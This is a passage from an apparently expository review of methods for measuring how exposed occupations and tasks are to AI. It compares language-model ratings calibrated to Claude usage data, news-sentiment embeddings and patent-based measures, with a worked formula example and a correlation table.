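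Use also isn't the same as exposure, because people may use Claude for a small part of a task without saving half the time, the rubric's threshold. Of the 1,288 tasks with recorded use in the calibration data, the calibrated ratings with context put 304, or 24%, in the lowest category. Many of these involve some drafting or record-keeping within work that AI can't otherwise speed up. Claude's records also miss some uses of AI, such as a lawyer's use of a specialized legal product. Calibrating to these records carries their bias into the ratings. Because only 7.6% of tasks have any recorded use, the fit favors whichever model gives the lowest scores, and one low-scoring model, Qwen3, received 51% of the total weight.

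Mouchel and colleagues also ran a test that didn't use Anthropic's data. They checked whether the ratings separate physical from non-physical tasks, using labels that researchers at Microsoft had produced with GPT-5. A non-physical task scored higher than a physical one 87% to 92% of the time with the seven models, and 82% of the time with the benchmark. These labels are independent of Claude, but the test still compares language models' ratings with another language model's output. It is also an easy test, and it doesn't show which non-physical tasks AI can do.

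Some differences between the ratings can't be settled by any criterion. The seven models and the benchmark differ most over tasks that AI could speed up only with additional software. If such tasks count half, the benchmark puts 36.2 million US workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5, and the calibrated ratings with context put 30.1 million there. If they don't count at all, the benchmark gives the lower figure, 5.5 million compared with 8.6 million. How much credit to give software that nobody has built yet depends on what the index is for. The same decision is implicit in an embedding measure's choice of texts, since a patent may describe a product on sale or one that was never built.

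### News articles as a measure of exposure

Patents are slow and usage records cover only one company's customers, so some researchers have turned to the news. Bouquet, Sheffi and Kaboli, in *News Sentiment as a Dynamic Predictor of Job Automation Risk*, processed about two million articles from the *New York Times* and the news agency Agence France-Presse. They used Sentence-BERT to find articles about automation and to match them with about 2,000 O*NET work activities, keeping only articles in the top 1% for similarity. A second model judged whether each article's tone was positive, neutral or negative. The exposure of task i is

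TE_i = Σ_a (s_a × ω_a × ω_ai) / Σ_a (ω_a × ω_ai),

where s_a is the sentiment score of article a, ω_a is its similarity to a description of AI automation, and ω_ai is its similarity to the task.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two articles match a task. The first has a sentiment score of 0.8 and similarities of 0.6 and 0.5, so its weight is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The second has a sentiment score of 0.2 and similarities of 0.5 and 0.2, so its weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The task's exposure is (0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10)/0.40 = 0.65.

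The division stops tasks from scoring high just because journalists write about them often, but it also makes the score an average of the articles' tone, with similarity affecting only the weights. Bouquet and colleagues designed the sentiment score to favor neutral articles because they considered strongly positive or negative ones likely to be opinionated. A task can therefore score high because reporters write about it in a neutral tone, whether or not AI can do it. In December 2023 the highest-scoring task was weighing parcels to determine shipping costs, and reading to students came third.

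To check the scores, Bouquet and colleagues correlated them with earlier measures across occupations.

| Earlier measure | Both news sources | *New York Times* only | Agence France-Presse only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Frey and Osborne | −0.29 | −0.29 | −0.22 |
| Webb, software | −0.10 | −0.31 | −0.09 |
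| Webb, robots | −0.50 | −0.52 | −0.28 |

The news scores' correlation of 0.67 with Felten's index is much higher than occ2vec's 0.35, and the news method and Felten's have almost nothing in common except O*NET. But Felten's index mostly separates desk work from physical work, and so do the news scores, which are highest for legal occupations and lowest for kitchen work. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the news scores can distinguish between desk jobs. The drop to 0.38 with the French agency's articles also suggests that the result depends on the news source, though Bouquet and colleagues describe their method as robust.

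Bouquet and colleagues count the positive correlations as support for their measure and explain the negative ones by saying that software and robots affect different jobs than AI does. Each explanation is reasonable, but together they leave few results that could have counted against the measure. Bouquet and colleagues also say they compared each study with news scores from the year it was published, but the scores begin in 2019, after Frey and Osborne's and Brynjolfsson's measures were published.

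Some studies had published only part of their results. Eloundou and colleagues listed 34 occupations with no exposed tasks, and 27 of these were in the bottom quarter of the news scores, compared with the 8 or 9 expected by chance. The news scores matched a 2023 study by Rakesh Kochhar on 15 of 19 highly exposed occupations but on only 7 of 19 with low exposure.

All of these tests measure agreement with ratings, so the best possible result would be to match them. The measure's advantage is that it can change from month to month, but the main analysis doesn't test whether a rise in a job's score comes before any change in its pay or employment. Until someone tests this, we won't know whether the measure is a "predictor", as the title calls it.

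### What each method does better

One argument for embedding-based measures is that they don't depend on anyone's opinion. Once a researcher has chosen the documents and the encoder, the same input gives the same score, and others can check the calculation. Ratings vary more than their decimal places suggest. Ledingham and colleagues report that when another team gave Eloundou's rubric word for word to three leading language models, the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. In Ledingham and colleagues' own tests, removing the numerical bands from the prompt moved the scores 27 times as far as rerunning the same prompt.

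Text-based measures also used to be far cheaper than ratings, but language models have removed most of that advantage. Ledingham and colleagues collected almost 22 million ratings for one study, and Mouchel and colleagues ran each of their seven models on a single graphics processor. Mouchel and colleagues also designed their index so that a new edition re-rates a task only if the most relevant passages have changed. Researchers therefore no longer have to use the same ratings for a decade.

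A patent from 1985 describes what inventors knew in 1985, while hindsight can affect a language model's rating. Embeddings of dated documents are therefore the better choice for historical questions, such as whether workers lost pay after a particular wave of inventions. Word2Vec has an advantage over newer encoders here because a researcher can train it exclusively on text written before the outcome. Patents are less useful for current AI, partly because chatbots and the products built on them are hard to patent. Steele and Cruz suggest that this is why Webb's scores are higher for engineering and physical work.

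Raters have an advantage in that they can consider whether a machine could finish the job. They can notice that a task requires a physical examination, that a mistake could kill someone, or that the part AI can do takes five minutes of a two-hour task. Mouchel and colleagues instructed their models to consider such things. With these instructions, the score for general pediatricians fell from 0.48 on the benchmark to 0.05, and the score for market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89. A similarity score can't be corrected this way because the wording of the task stays the same.

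Raters can also be confidently wrong. In the same exercise, the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, which is hard to accept when software can already transcribe speech. Readers can at least find the mistake when the reasons are published. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that language models may misjudge their own abilities, and that their answers may repeat the most common claims about a job on the internet.

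Ratings are the better way to find out which tasks in a present-day job AI can do, preferably ratings from several models, with a sample checked by people who know the work. Embeddings are more useful before and after the rating. They can match millions of job advertisements to task lists, find evidence for a rater to read, and pick out tasks that resemble new inventions and so are worth rating again. A large gap between a task's embedding score and its rating is a good reason to have a person review the task.
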